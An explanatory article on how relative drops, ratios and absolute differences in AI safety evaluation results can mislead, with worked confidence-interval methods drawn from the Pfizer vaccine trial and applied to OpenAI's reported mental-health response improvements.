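# Relative drops and ratios in AI safety evaluation, and how they mislead

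## What a relative drop measures and why evaluators use it

A relative drop is the amount by which a change to an AI system reduces the rate of an unwanted behaviour, as a share of the rate before the change. AI developers and outside researchers report relative drops from safety evaluations, in which they give a model a set of prompts or tasks and count the bad responses, such as poison recipes or invented medical facts.

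Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of test prompts, its developer retrains it, and the new version gives them to 4%. The developer can accurately report that failures fell by 6 percentage points, that the new version fails 0.4 times as often as the old one, that failures fell by 60%, or that harmless answers rose by just under 7%, from 90% to 96%. Someone who reads only that failures fell by 60% will think the retraining was much more effective than someone who reads only that harmless answers rose by 7%.

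Medical statisticians have argued over this for decades. In *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to a 1958 article by the physician Mindel Sheps, who distinguished the choice between counting failures and counting successes from the choice between comparing them in relative and absolute terms.

### The measures and their formulas

The failure rate is the share of tested responses or runs that show the unwanted behaviour. Evaluators compare a new result with a baseline, which can be a model, group or condition. Here, the baseline is the model before retraining. Its failure rate is p₀, and the new failure rate is p₁.

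| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | p₁ − p₀ | −6 percentage points |
| Ratio of rates | p₁ / p₀ | 0.4 |
| Relative drop | 1 − p₁ / p₀ | 60% |
| Headroom closed | (s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀) | 60% |

The last row uses scores, s₀ and s₁, instead of failure rates. Headroom is the distance from the baseline score to a perfect score of 1, and headroom closed is the share of that distance that a method covers.

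The two 60% figures match because headroom closed equals the relative drop in failures when the score is one minus the failure rate. In that case, s₁ − s₀ = (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₀) = p₀ − p₁, and the headroom 1 − s₀ is p₀. Headroom closed is therefore (p₀ − p₁) / p₀, or 1 − p₁ / p₀, which is the relative drop in failures. De Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2023) use the same quantity, under the name "Relative Error Reduction", in *DUMB*, a set of nine Dutch language tests. In their example, a model that moves from 80% to 85% accuracy gains 5 of the 20 points available, or 25%, and its error rate falls by the same 25%, from 20% to 15%.

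The relative drop in failures equals the share of headroom closed only when the best attainable score is 1. If mislabelled questions cap the score at 0.98, a rise from 0.90 to 0.96 closes 75% of the true headroom, but measured failures drop by 60%. Researchers sometimes replace the 1 with a stronger model's score. The result, called "performance gap recovered", is a different measure, the share of the gap to the stronger model's score that was closed.

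### The case for relative numbers

Relative numbers let evaluators compare tests of different difficulty. De Vries and colleagues expected about 95% accuracy on labelling parts of speech and about 70% on a test of causal reasoning. One extra percentage point removes a fifth of the errors on the first test and about a thirtieth on the second, yet a plain average of scores counts the two gains equally. The same problem arises in medicine when patients' starting risks differ widely. A fall in risk from 40% to 10% equals a fall from 4% to 1% on the ratio scale, but *Targeting relative risk heterogeneity with causal forests* (2023) points out that the first counts ten times as much on the absolute scale.

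Ranking models by relative error reduction instead of mean score can change which one looks better. In *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark that adopted the Dutch metric, the English model DeBERTaV3-Large and the local baseline SlovakBERT have the same mean score, 83.95. But the English model's average relative error reduction is −10%, meaning that its error rate is 10% higher than SlovakBERT's when the relative changes are averaged over the nine tasks. It scored 9 points higher on a hard inference task, which cut errors there by 26%. On sentiment analysis, where SlovakBERT was already 97.6% accurate, it scored less than one point lower, but that raised errors by 39%. Giving small losses this much weight is useful only if the last few errors on an easy test matter as much as the metric implies. A relative drop in errors can never exceed 100% but has no lower limit, so one bad result on a nearly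 solved test can outweigh several good ones.

A better reason to use relative numbers is that a fix may remove the same share of failures on every test. Suppose a filter catches 60% of the harmful answers a model would otherwise give, whatever the topic. It would cut the failure rate from 50% to 20% on one test and from 5% to 2% on another. The absolute drops are 30 points and 3 points, but the relative drop is 60% on both, which is the share of harmful answers the filter catches.

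Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) work out when this reasoning holds in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* Their example is penicillin, which prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose throat infection comes from a susceptible strain. If two groups have the same share of such patients, the ratio of the rates with and without penicillin is the same in both, even if one group starts at much higher risk. This requires that penicillin never causes rheumatic fever in someone who would have escaped it, and that susceptibility is independent of whatever sets the baseline risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues call these assumptions strong, and they are also strong for AI systems. A test may have a high baseline failure rate because its prompts are cleverly written, and such prompts may well get past the new filter too.

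*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from AI. They trained a small model to write a short hint that a larger image-reading model receives before it answers a question. Across 17 pairings of model and benchmark, the gain shrank by about 1.9 points for every 10 points of starting accuracy (a correlation of −0.60). When they divided each gain by the errors that remained to be fixed, the correlation weakened to −0.19, too small to distinguish from chance. This is the pattern we would expect if hints fixed a constant share of the errors, though a sample of 17 pairings could easily miss a moderate trend.

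The hints also spoiled some answers that had been right, which violates the first of the two conditions. If a fix repairs a share R of failures and spoils a share H of good responses, the relative drop is R − H × (1 − p₀) / p₀, where p₀ is the baseline failure rate. The second term grows quickly as failures become rare. For example, a fix that repairs half of all failures and spoils 2% of good responses yields a relative drop of 42% from a baseline failure rate of 20%, but only 2% from a baseline of 4%. Hou and colleagues found that for models that already answered 84% to 92% of questions correctly, each percentage point of H cancelled 5 to 11 points of R.

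Medical researchers have tested the idea on far more data. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviewers of medical trials, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) conclude that relative measures vary less from study to study, on average, than absolute ones. They add that no measure is best in every case. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, which pools 17 trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs, provides a clear exception. For the same reduction in cholesterol, the relative drop in cardiovascular events was 36% in populations where 1% of untreated people had an event each year, and 13% where 3% did. Multiplying each drop by its event rate gives absolute differences of about 0.36 and 0.39 percentage points a year, so here the absolute measure varied less.

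Evaluators also use relative drops because they are convenient. "Failures fell by 60%" has no units and fits in a headline, and readers can follow it without knowing how hard the test was or what a normal failure rate looks like.

### The case for absolute differences

A relative drop doesn't show how many failures a fix prevents. If a model answers a million prompts of some kind, cutting its failure rate from 10% to 4% means 60,000 fewer bad answers. Cutting the rate from 0.01% to 0.004% is also a 60% relative drop, but it means only 60 fewer bad answers.

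Colnet and colleagues give a medical example with real figures. Drugs for high blood pressure multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 both in patients at moderate risk and in patients at mild risk. In the moderate group the risk fell by 8 percentage points, so doctors must treat 13 people to prevent one stroke. In the mild group it fell by 0.6 percentage points, so they must treat 167. Anyone weighing the drugs' cost or side effects needs these absolute reductions. Similarly, when a safety fix makes a model refuse some harmless requests, the developer can weigh failures avoided against refusals added only if both are counts or rates. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, recommend absolute measures for such trade-offs.

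Relative figures also sway people. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* reports that clinicians are more willing to prescribe a drug described as cutting the risk of death by 50% than the same drug described as lowering the risk from 2% to 1% or as preventing one death per 100 patients. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* gives the well-known example of mammography screening, where a claimed 25% reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer means one fewer death per 1,000 women.

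The absolute difference also stays the same size whether one counts failures or good responses, changing only from −6 points to +6 points. The ratio of rates changes from 0.4 to 1.07, and one ratio can't be calculated from the other without the baseline. As a rule of thumb, Higgins and colleagues suggest counting the less common outcome, which in most safety tests is failure.

But an absolute difference measured on one test often doesn't carry over to other settings. A fix that lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points on one test cannot do so on a test where the model fails only 7% of the time. This matters in AI safety because many tests consist of prompts that researchers wrote to provoke failures. Ordinary users send such prompts far less often, so the 6-point drop on the test doesn't estimate how many failures the fix prevents in ordinary use. The relative drop might carry over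 if the fix blocks a fixed share of failures.

It is sensible to report both the relative and the absolute drop, along with the two rates behind them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised medical trials, recommends this when the outcome is yes or no. But *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both kinds of measure.

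### Chance error in a rate and in a ratio

The 10% and 4% failure rates are estimates from a limited number of prompts. If the 10% came from 20 failures in 200 trials, another 200 prompts of the same kind might have produced 16 failures, or 25, with no change in the model. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators treat their questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population and estimate how far the rate in the sample is likely to be from the rate in that population.

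The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a failure rate p from n independent trials it is √(p(1 − p) / n), so here it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 5.8% to 14.2%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

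This simple interval works tolerably with 20 failures, but with very few its lower end can fall below zero, and other formulas do better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods for small AI evaluations and finds that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals perform best on simulated yes-or-no data. The Wilson interval for 20 failures in 200 trials is 6.6% to 14.9%, slightly higher than the simple interval. Neither formula helps if the trials are not independent. Twenty prompts in ten wordings each provide less information than 200 independent prompts. On one reading test with grouped questions, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one.

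If the retrained model failed 8 times in another 200 trials, its failure rate is 4%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The absolute difference of 6 points therefore has a standard error of √(2.1² + 1.4²), about 2.5 points, and a 95% interval from 1 to 11 points.

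A ratio's relative error combines the relative errors of its two rates. The baseline's standard error is 21% of the baseline, and the new rate's is 35% of the new rate, because 8 failures give a less precise estimate than 20 do. Together they give the ratio a standard error of about 41% of its value. A successful fix increases this percentage because it leaves fewer failures to count.

Division also makes the interval lopsided. Suppose the new rate stays at 4% while the baseline moves to either end of its simple interval. At a baseline of 14.2%, the relative drop is 72%, 12 points above the reported 60%. At 5.8%, it is 32%, 28 points below. Equal steps in the baseline have unequal effects because dividing by a smaller number raises the ratio more than dividing by a larger one lowers it. Ratios run from 0 to infinity with "no change" at 1, and Higgins and colleagues note that a halving and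 a doubling, which ought to cancel, average to 1.25. Statisticians therefore work with the logarithms of ratios, which do cancel in this case. An interval calculated this way, which allows for error in both rates, puts the relative drop between 11% and 82%.

A relative drop is especially easy to misread in three situations. The first is when there are few events, because a few more or fewer failures would change the percentage a lot. The second is when the starting rate is near 0% or 100%, because it has little room to move in one direction and the choice between counting failures and counting successes matters most. The third is when the baseline changes, because dividing by the rate for a different model, group or condition changes the percentage even though the new system has stayed the same.

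## Vaccine trials: how to put an interval on a relative drop

Vaccine efficacy is a relative drop. It is one minus the ratio of the disease rate among vaccinated people to the rate among people who received a placebo. The same statistics apply to a fix that makes a model's failures rarer, and medical statisticians were already comparing ways to put an interval on vaccine efficacy in the 1990s.

The 2020 trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine randomly assigned each participant to two doses of vaccine or two of placebo. In a briefing document for advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, Pfizer (2020) reported 8 cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, counting from seven days after the second dose. The efficacy was 95.0%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. This is a Bayesian interval, which means that, given the data and some prior assumptions,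 there is a 95% probability that the true efficacy lies inside it.

The vaccine group had 1 case of severe Covid-19 after the first dose, and the placebo group had 9. That is an efficacy of 88.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.1% to 99.7%. The two estimates are only 6 points apart, but the first interval is 7 points wide and the second is 80.

### The log-ratio interval

The simplest method needs only a calculator. The ratio of rates is close to the ratio of cases, 8/162 = 0.0494, because the two groups were almost the same size and researchers followed them for almost the same length of time.

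When events are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A count of x therefore has a standard error of about √x, or 1/√x of the count. That is 35% for the 8 vaccine cases and 8% for the 162 placebo cases.

A small change in the logarithm of a number equals the relative change in the number itself, so 1/√x is also the standard error of ln x. The logarithm of the ratio is ln 8 − ln 162 = −3.008. The squared standard errors add, which gives

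SE = √(1/8 + 1/162) = 0.362.

The 95% interval for the logarithm is −3.008 ± 1.96 × 0.362, or −3.718 to −2.298. Undoing the logarithm gives ratios of 0.024 and 0.100, and subtracting each from one gives efficacy limits of 97.6% and 90.0%. Gasparini, Di Trani and Ratta (2026), in *New, Shorter Small-Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy*, also allow for the slightly different observation times and get 89.9% to 97.6%.

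The method finds the limits by multiplying and dividing the ratio by the same factor, here 2.03, so the interval for the relative drop extends further below the estimate than above it and can never exceed 100%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 8 cases in the vaccine group. Even with an unlimited number of placebo cases, the standard error would fall only from 0.362 to 0.354, and the lower limit would rise from 90.0% to 90.1%.

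When events are not rare, the standard error becomes √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people or prompts. This formula gives the interval of 11% to 82% for a model whose failures fell from 20 in 200 trials to 8 in 200.

### The exact interval and the trial's Bayesian one

The log-ratio method assumes that the error in ln 8 is roughly bell-shaped, which is doubtful for so small a count. The exact method avoids this assumption by treating the total of 170 cases as fixed and modeling how many of them fell in the vaccine group. If the vaccine did nothing, each case would be equally likely to come from either group. If the vaccine multiplies the rate of disease by ρ, each case comes from the vaccine group with probability θ = ρ/(1 + ρ). The number of cases in the vaccine group then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 170 tosses of a coin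 that lands heads with probability θ.

The observed share of cases in the vaccine group is 8/170, or 4.7%. The lower limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) is 2.1%, the θ at which 8 or more vaccine cases would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 9.1%, the θ at which 8 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Efficacy is 1 − θ/(1 − θ), so these limits correspond to efficacies of 97.9% and 90.0%.

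The trial's headline interval uses the same binomial share but adds a prior, a distribution describing what the analysts assume about θ before they see any cases. Pfizer chose a beta distribution with parameters 0.700102 and 1. Beta distributions are convenient because updating them only takes addition. Adding the 8 vaccine cases to the first parameter and the 162 placebo cases to the second gives a beta distribution with parameters 8.700102 and 163. The middle 95% of this distribution, converted to efficacy and adjusted for observation time, runs from 90.3% to 97.6%. The protocol also required a probability above 98.6% that efficacy exceeded 30%, and the calculated probability was above 99.99%.

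The statistician Stephen Senn (2021) suspects that Pfizer started from the usual flat prior, with both parameters equal to 1, and then lowered the first until the mean of θ matched an efficacy of 30%. That would explain the six decimal places. The resulting prior doesn't describe what anyone believed about the vaccine, but it carries about as much information as 1.7 extra cases, so it hardly matters beside 170 real ones.

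It matters more when cases are few. Gasparini and colleagues applied all three methods to published data from the trial, including some of its subgroups:

| Group | Cases (vaccine, placebo) | People at risk | Efficacy | Log-ratio interval | Exact interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, March 2021 | 77, 850 | 41,425 | 91.3% | 89.0 to 93.1 | 89.0 to 93.2 | 89.0 to 93.1 |
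| All, November 2020 | 8, 162 | 34,922 | 95.0% | 89.9 to 97.6 | 90.0 to 97.9 | 90.3 to 97.6 |
| Over 65 | 1, 19 | 7,728 | 94.7% | 60.5 to 99.3 | 66.7 to 99.9 | 71.7 to 99.2 |
| Brazil | 1, 8 | 2,250 | 87.7% | 1.7 to 98.5 | 8.3 to 99.7 | 29.6 to 98.4 |

The choice of method makes no practical difference with hundreds of cases, but with 9 cases the lower limit could be 2%, 8% or 30%, depending on the method. A company that chose its method after seeing the data could pick the one with the highest lower limit.

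Statisticians don't fully agree on which method is best. In simulations with 40 or more expected cases, Gasparini and colleagues found that all three intervals contained the true efficacy about 95% of the time or slightly more, and that the exact interval was the most cautious. Wei, Wang and Yin (2022), in *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19*, compared five methods and found that all except the exact one could miss the true efficacy more often than the stated 5%, even with many cases. The exact method guarantees that it won't exceed this rate but gives a wider interval, which seems acceptable for a safety claim.

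### Why the number of events matters more than the number of participants

The analysis of severe disease included more people than the main analysis (43,355 compared with 36,523), but its interval was eleven times as wide because it had 10 events instead of 170.

The width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of cases. In the full log-ratio formula, the numbers of participants enter only through 1/n₁ and 1/n₀. In the main analysis these two terms add up to 0.0001, while the terms for the cases add up to 0.13. For severe disease the case terms are 1/1 + 1/9 = 1.11, which gives a standard error of 1.05 and an interval from 12% to 99%. Pfizer used the exact method for this figure. When the groups are equal, that method doesn't use the number of participants at all, so one case against nine would give the same interval in a trial of 400 people as in a trial of 4 million.

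More participants narrow the interval only because they produce more cases, so the trial's designers scheduled the final analysis for when 164 cases had occurred.

Only 4 of the severe cases occurred at least seven days after the second dose in people with no sign of earlier infection, 1 in the vaccine group and 3 in the placebo group. The efficacy was 66.4%, with a credible interval from −124.8% to 96.3%. A negative efficacy means more disease among the vaccinated, so these data alone could not rule out that the vaccine more than doubled the risk. Pfizer reported a 74% probability that efficacy exceeded 30%, well short of the required 98.6%, and put this down to the small number of severe cases. (In the week after the second dose there was a single severe case, in the placebo group, so efficacy was "100%" with an interval starting at −3,800%.)

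Later data narrowed the main interval. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* reports an efficacy of 91.3%, with an interval from 89.0% to 93.2%. This estimate is lower than the first but inside the first interval. The fall may be partly due to chance, which is all the first interval allowed for, and partly due to protection weakening over time.

In a model test, failures take the place of cases. Suppose a model fails on 5 of 100 prompts before a fix and on 1 of 100 after it. The developer can report 80% fewer failures, but only 1 of the 6 failures came after the fix, and for that split the exact method gives an interval from −79% to 99.6%. The interval would be the same if each run had used 1,000 prompts and produced the same failures.

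### Why dividing an absolute interval by the baseline goes wrong

Dividing both limits of an interval for the absolute difference by the baseline rate gives only a rough interval for the relative drop, because it ignores the uncertainty in the baseline rate.

In the vaccine trial, 0.044% of the vaccine group and 0.884% of the placebo group fell ill. The difference is 0.84 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.98. Dividing these limits by 0.884% gives an efficacy between 79% and 111%. The upper limit is impossible, because a vaccine can't prevent more than 100% of cases.

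The shortcut treats the baseline as a known constant, but the same 162 placebo cases appear in both the difference and the baseline. If chance had produced 185 placebo cases instead, the difference would have been 177 cases and efficacy would have been 177/185, or 95.7%, almost unchanged. The shortcut would still divide by 162, giving 177/162, or 109%.

The statistician Edgar Fieller's method handles this correctly. It keeps every ratio r that is compatible with the data, meaning that the new average minus r times the baseline average is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. That standard error is √(SE₁² + r² × SE₀²), where SE₁ and SE₀ are the standard errors of the new and baseline averages. The shortcut in effect sets r to 1 inside the square root. When the true ratio is well below 1, as with a vaccine or a successful fix, this exaggerates the baseline's contribution and makes the interval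 too wide. When the ratio is above 1, as when a model improves people's scores, the interval is too narrow.

The second error is more dangerous because it makes a result look more certain than it is. *Confidence Intervals & P-values for Percent Change / Relative Difference*, a guide from Analytics Toolkit, which sells software for website experiments, gives an example with two groups of 1,360 visitors, where 10% of one group and 12% of the other make a purchase. With each limit set at 95% one-sided confidence, the shortcut puts the relative increase between 0.3% and 39.7%, while Fieller's method gives 0.3% to 44.1%. The lower limits agree because r is close to 1 there. The guide recommends a formula from a 2009 paper by Kohavi and colleagues, which gives −0.5% to 43.1%, and concludes that the increase is no longer statistically significant. That conclusion is hard to accept, since "the difference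 is zero" and "the ratio is one" are the same hypothesis. The guide's simulations of the shortcut are more useful. When the true increase was 40%, the shortcut's error rate was 1.7 times the stated rate.

*Applying the Delta method in metric analytics (2018)* explains Fieller's interval for analysts of online experiments, and *CharacterFlywheel (2026)* uses it to report percentage changes in how much people use deployed language models. The interval suits averages over many users, but it assumes normally distributed errors in both averages, so the log-ratio or exact method is better for a count as small as 8.

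The reverse shortcut, multiplying the limits of a ratio by a fixed baseline to get an absolute interval, has a similar fault because it ignores chance error in the baseline. *COVID-19 Vaccination in Patients With Inflammatory Bowel Disease* cites an assessment by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that sensibly gives both a ratio of 0.05 (0.02 to 0.10) and an absolute drop of 9 cases per 1,000 people (8 to 9 fewer). The absolute interval seems to have been calculated with this shortcut, using a baseline of about 9 per 1,000. Allowing for chance error in both groups gives a wider interval, from 7.0 to 9.8 fewer.

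### Intervals for small model tests

Evaluators need a sound interval for each of two failure rates before they can trust the ratio between them. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent observations has a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Many tests of large language models (LLMs) have too few questions for this approximation to be reliable. Expert-written questions are expensive, and some tests have only 15 or 20.

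Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They used simulated tests because nobody knows a real model's true rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which makes 80,000 tests. Then they built intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate.

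With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the data many times, also had coverage below 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95%.

Those figures average over all true rates from 0 to 1, but safety tests usually involve rates near zero, where the normal approximation is least accurate. If a model's true failure rate is 2%, a test of 100 prompts will find no failures 13% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, 0%, and misses the true rate. In this example, intervals labelled 95% would contain the true rate only about 87% of the time.

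The alternatives are easy to compare on a small example, a model that fails on 1 of 20 prompts:

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Beta-binomial, flat prior | 1.2% to 23.8% |

The normal approximation calculates the standard error from the observed rate of 5%, as if that were the truth. The Wilson interval instead goes through all possible true rates and keeps each one that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that the candidate rate itself implies. (Fieller's method applies the same idea to ratios.) For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the limits are

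[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.05 and n = 20, the centre of the interval is 12.3%, well above the observed 5%. It makes sense for the interval to lean upwards, because a true rate of 20% could produce a single failure in 20 trials, while a true rate below zero is impossible.

The Clopper-Pearson interval works as it did for the vaccine trial, with failures replacing vaccine cases and prompts replacing all cases. It guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, so its coverage is often above 95%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because it is narrower.

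The beta-binomial method starts from a flat prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For 1 failure in 20 trials, the parameters are 2 and 20, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 1.2% to 23.8%.

The Bayesian method also extends easily to comparisons. To compare two models, Bowyer and colleagues draw thousands of values from each model's beta distribution, calculate the difference for each pair of draws, and take the middle 95% of the results. When they tested the method on differences and odds ratios, its coverage stayed close to the stated level at every sample size. An evaluator can get an interval for a relative drop in the same way, by calculating one minus the ratio of each pair, though Bowyer and colleagues didn't test that case.

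Bayesian methods depend on the prior, and a developer could choose a favourable one. Bowyer and colleagues answer that with a flat prior, the result depends on the data, and in their checks with mismatched priors the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. They also simulated tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. At small sample sizes, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage, while the grouped standard errors that Miller recommends did not.

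Many evaluators would say that simple formulas are good enough for tests with thousands of items, and Bowyer and colleagues agree. They argue, however, that nobody can say in advance how many items are enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

The normal approximation can also be inaccurate for a large safety test if almost none of the items produce a failure. The vaccine trial illustrates this. The vaccine group had 18,198 people, but only 8 fell ill. The approximation puts the expected number of cases between 2.5 and 13.5, while the exact interval is 3.5 to 15.8. The approximation is reliable when there are plenty of failures and plenty of successes, whatever the total.

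### What a trial has that a model test often lacks

All of these formulas apply to AI models as well as vaccines, since they need only counts. But they measure only chance error, and the vaccine trial controlled other kinds of error through its design. Senn thinks good design and conduct mattered more to the Pfizer-BioNTech result than the choice between Bayesian and other methods.

Random assignment meant that the two groups differed only by chance before the first injection. A model test can go further and remove differences between prompts by running both versions on the same ones. Problems more often come from how developers choose the prompts. If they collect prompts on which the old model failed, some of those failures happened by chance, so running the unchanged old model again would already show a drop in failures.

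The trial also fixed its definition of a case, the period for counting cases, the statistical method and the threshold for success in a protocol before anyone saw the results. These choices have large effects. Counting every case from the first dose onwards, including those in people with signs of earlier infection, gives 50 cases in the vaccine group and 275 in the placebo group, and an efficacy of 82% instead of 95%.

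The definition of a case matters even more. A comment below Senn's article quotes Peter Doshi, an editor at the medical journal BMJ, who pointed to 3,410 suspected but unconfirmed cases of Covid-19, 1,594 in the vaccine group and 1,816 in the placebo group. Adding these to the confirmed cases would cut efficacy to 19%. That figure is probably far too low, because many people with a cough and a negative test have some other illness, which the vaccine could not prevent. But Pfizer had committed in advance to counting only confirmed cases, so nobody could suspect it of picking the definition that gave the best number. Developers who test their own models often publish no such plan, so readers can't tell how many definitions of failure, prompt sets or graders they tried.

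Finally, the people who assessed participants didn't know who had received the vaccine. Wei and colleagues examined uneven detection of cases. If the diagnostic test misses more infections in the vaccine group than in the placebo group, the vaccine looks better than it is. Model tests have the same weakness when another model grades the answers. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of harmful answers in the old model's blunt style but only 60% in the new model's more polite one. Even if both models give harmful answers equally often, the measured failure rate will drop by a third, and testing more prompts will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

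## One update, several percentages: ChatGPT in mental health conversations

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Three weeks later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that the new model fell short of its desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often.

Written guides, which OpenAI reviewed with clinicians, define the desired behaviour. A response fails if, for example, it affirms a user's delusion or encourages someone to replace friends with ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated failure rates in real use, asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate responses, and ran automated tests in which another AI model graded the answers. In the table, "August GPT-5" is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August 2025, and GPT-4o is an older model.

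| Topic | Evidence | Compared with | Sample size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Real use | August GPT-5 | Not given | 65% fewer failures |
| | Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 677 | 39% fewer failures |
| | Automated test | August GPT-5 | Over 1,000 | Compliance up from 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Real use | August GPT-5 | Not given | 65% fewer failures |
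| | Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 630 | 52% fewer failures |
| | Automated test | August GPT-5 | Over 1,000 | Compliance up from 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | Real use | August GPT-5 | Not given | About 80% fewer failures |
| | Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 507 | 42% fewer failures |
| | Automated test | August GPT-5 | Over 1,000 | Compliance up from 50% to 97% |

OpenAI gave no interval for any of these figures. It also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. It described the October model as safer in long conversations about self-harm and better at staying safe as those conversations continued.

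The headline range of 65% to 80% comes from the real-use rows. These figures matter most to users, but outsiders can't check them because OpenAI published neither the failure rates nor the number of conversations. For self-harm, the 65% also includes the effect of extra safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model.

Finding the relevant conversations is hard too. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The false alarms don't change the relative drop if both models answer those messages well, but they shrink it if both models fail on them at the same rate.

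### Which results allow an interval

The automated results include a rate for each model, so anyone can convert them to relative drops. The intervals below use the log-ratio method from the vaccine trial and assume 1,000 independent conversations for each model.

| Automated test | Failure rate | Absolute drop | Relative drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% to 8% | 65 points | 89% | 86% to 91% |
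| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 14 points | 61% | 51% to 69% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 47 points | 94% | 91% to 96% |

(The 65-point absolute drop in the mental health test has nothing to do with the 65% relative drop in real use, though the two are easy to confuse.)

For self-harm, the assumed counts are 230 failures in 1,000 conversations before the update and 90 in 1,000 after, a ratio of 0.39. The standard error of the log ratio is √(1/90 − 1/1000 + 1/230 − 1/1000) = 0.116. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.26 gives a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.49. This formula treats the two groups as independent, but both models probably answered the same conversations, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals.

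OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more precise scores. Compliance rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 on emotional reliance, so noncompliance fell by 90% and 95% in relative terms. OpenAI seems to have cut off the decimals for its blog post instead of rounding them.

The self-harm figures don't match, however. The addendum has two self-harm tests, one about users' intentions (0.874 to 0.933) and one about requests for instructions (0.805 to 0.890). The relative drops in failure rate are 47% and 44%, well below the 61% from the blog post's figures. OpenAI doesn't explain how the test in the post relates to these two.

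Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the clinicians' results because OpenAI left out the failure rates. The log-ratio formula requires the number of failures for each model, but a 39% drop could mean a fall from 60% to 37% or from 10% to 6%.

The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, and OpenAI writes that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so each sample size probably covers the old and new models together. If the 677 mental health responses were split evenly between GPT-4o and the new model, and GPT-4o failed 60% of the time, the interval for the 39% drop would run from 28% to 48%. With the same split and a 10% failure rate for GPT-4o, the interval would run from −3% to 64%, and the ratings would be compatible with no improvement. A proper interval would also depend on whether both models answered the same conversations and whether several clinicians rated the same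 response.

The percentages range from 39% to 94% mainly because OpenAI compared different models on different conversations with different graders. Chance error can't explain most of that spread, at least for the automated tests, whose confidence intervals are narrow.

### The same model against two baselines

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other results compare it with August GPT-5. This difference in baseline alone can change the percentage. If the new model fails 8% of the time, its failure rate is 89% lower than that of a model that fails 73% of the time, but only 38% lower than that of one that fails 13% of the time.

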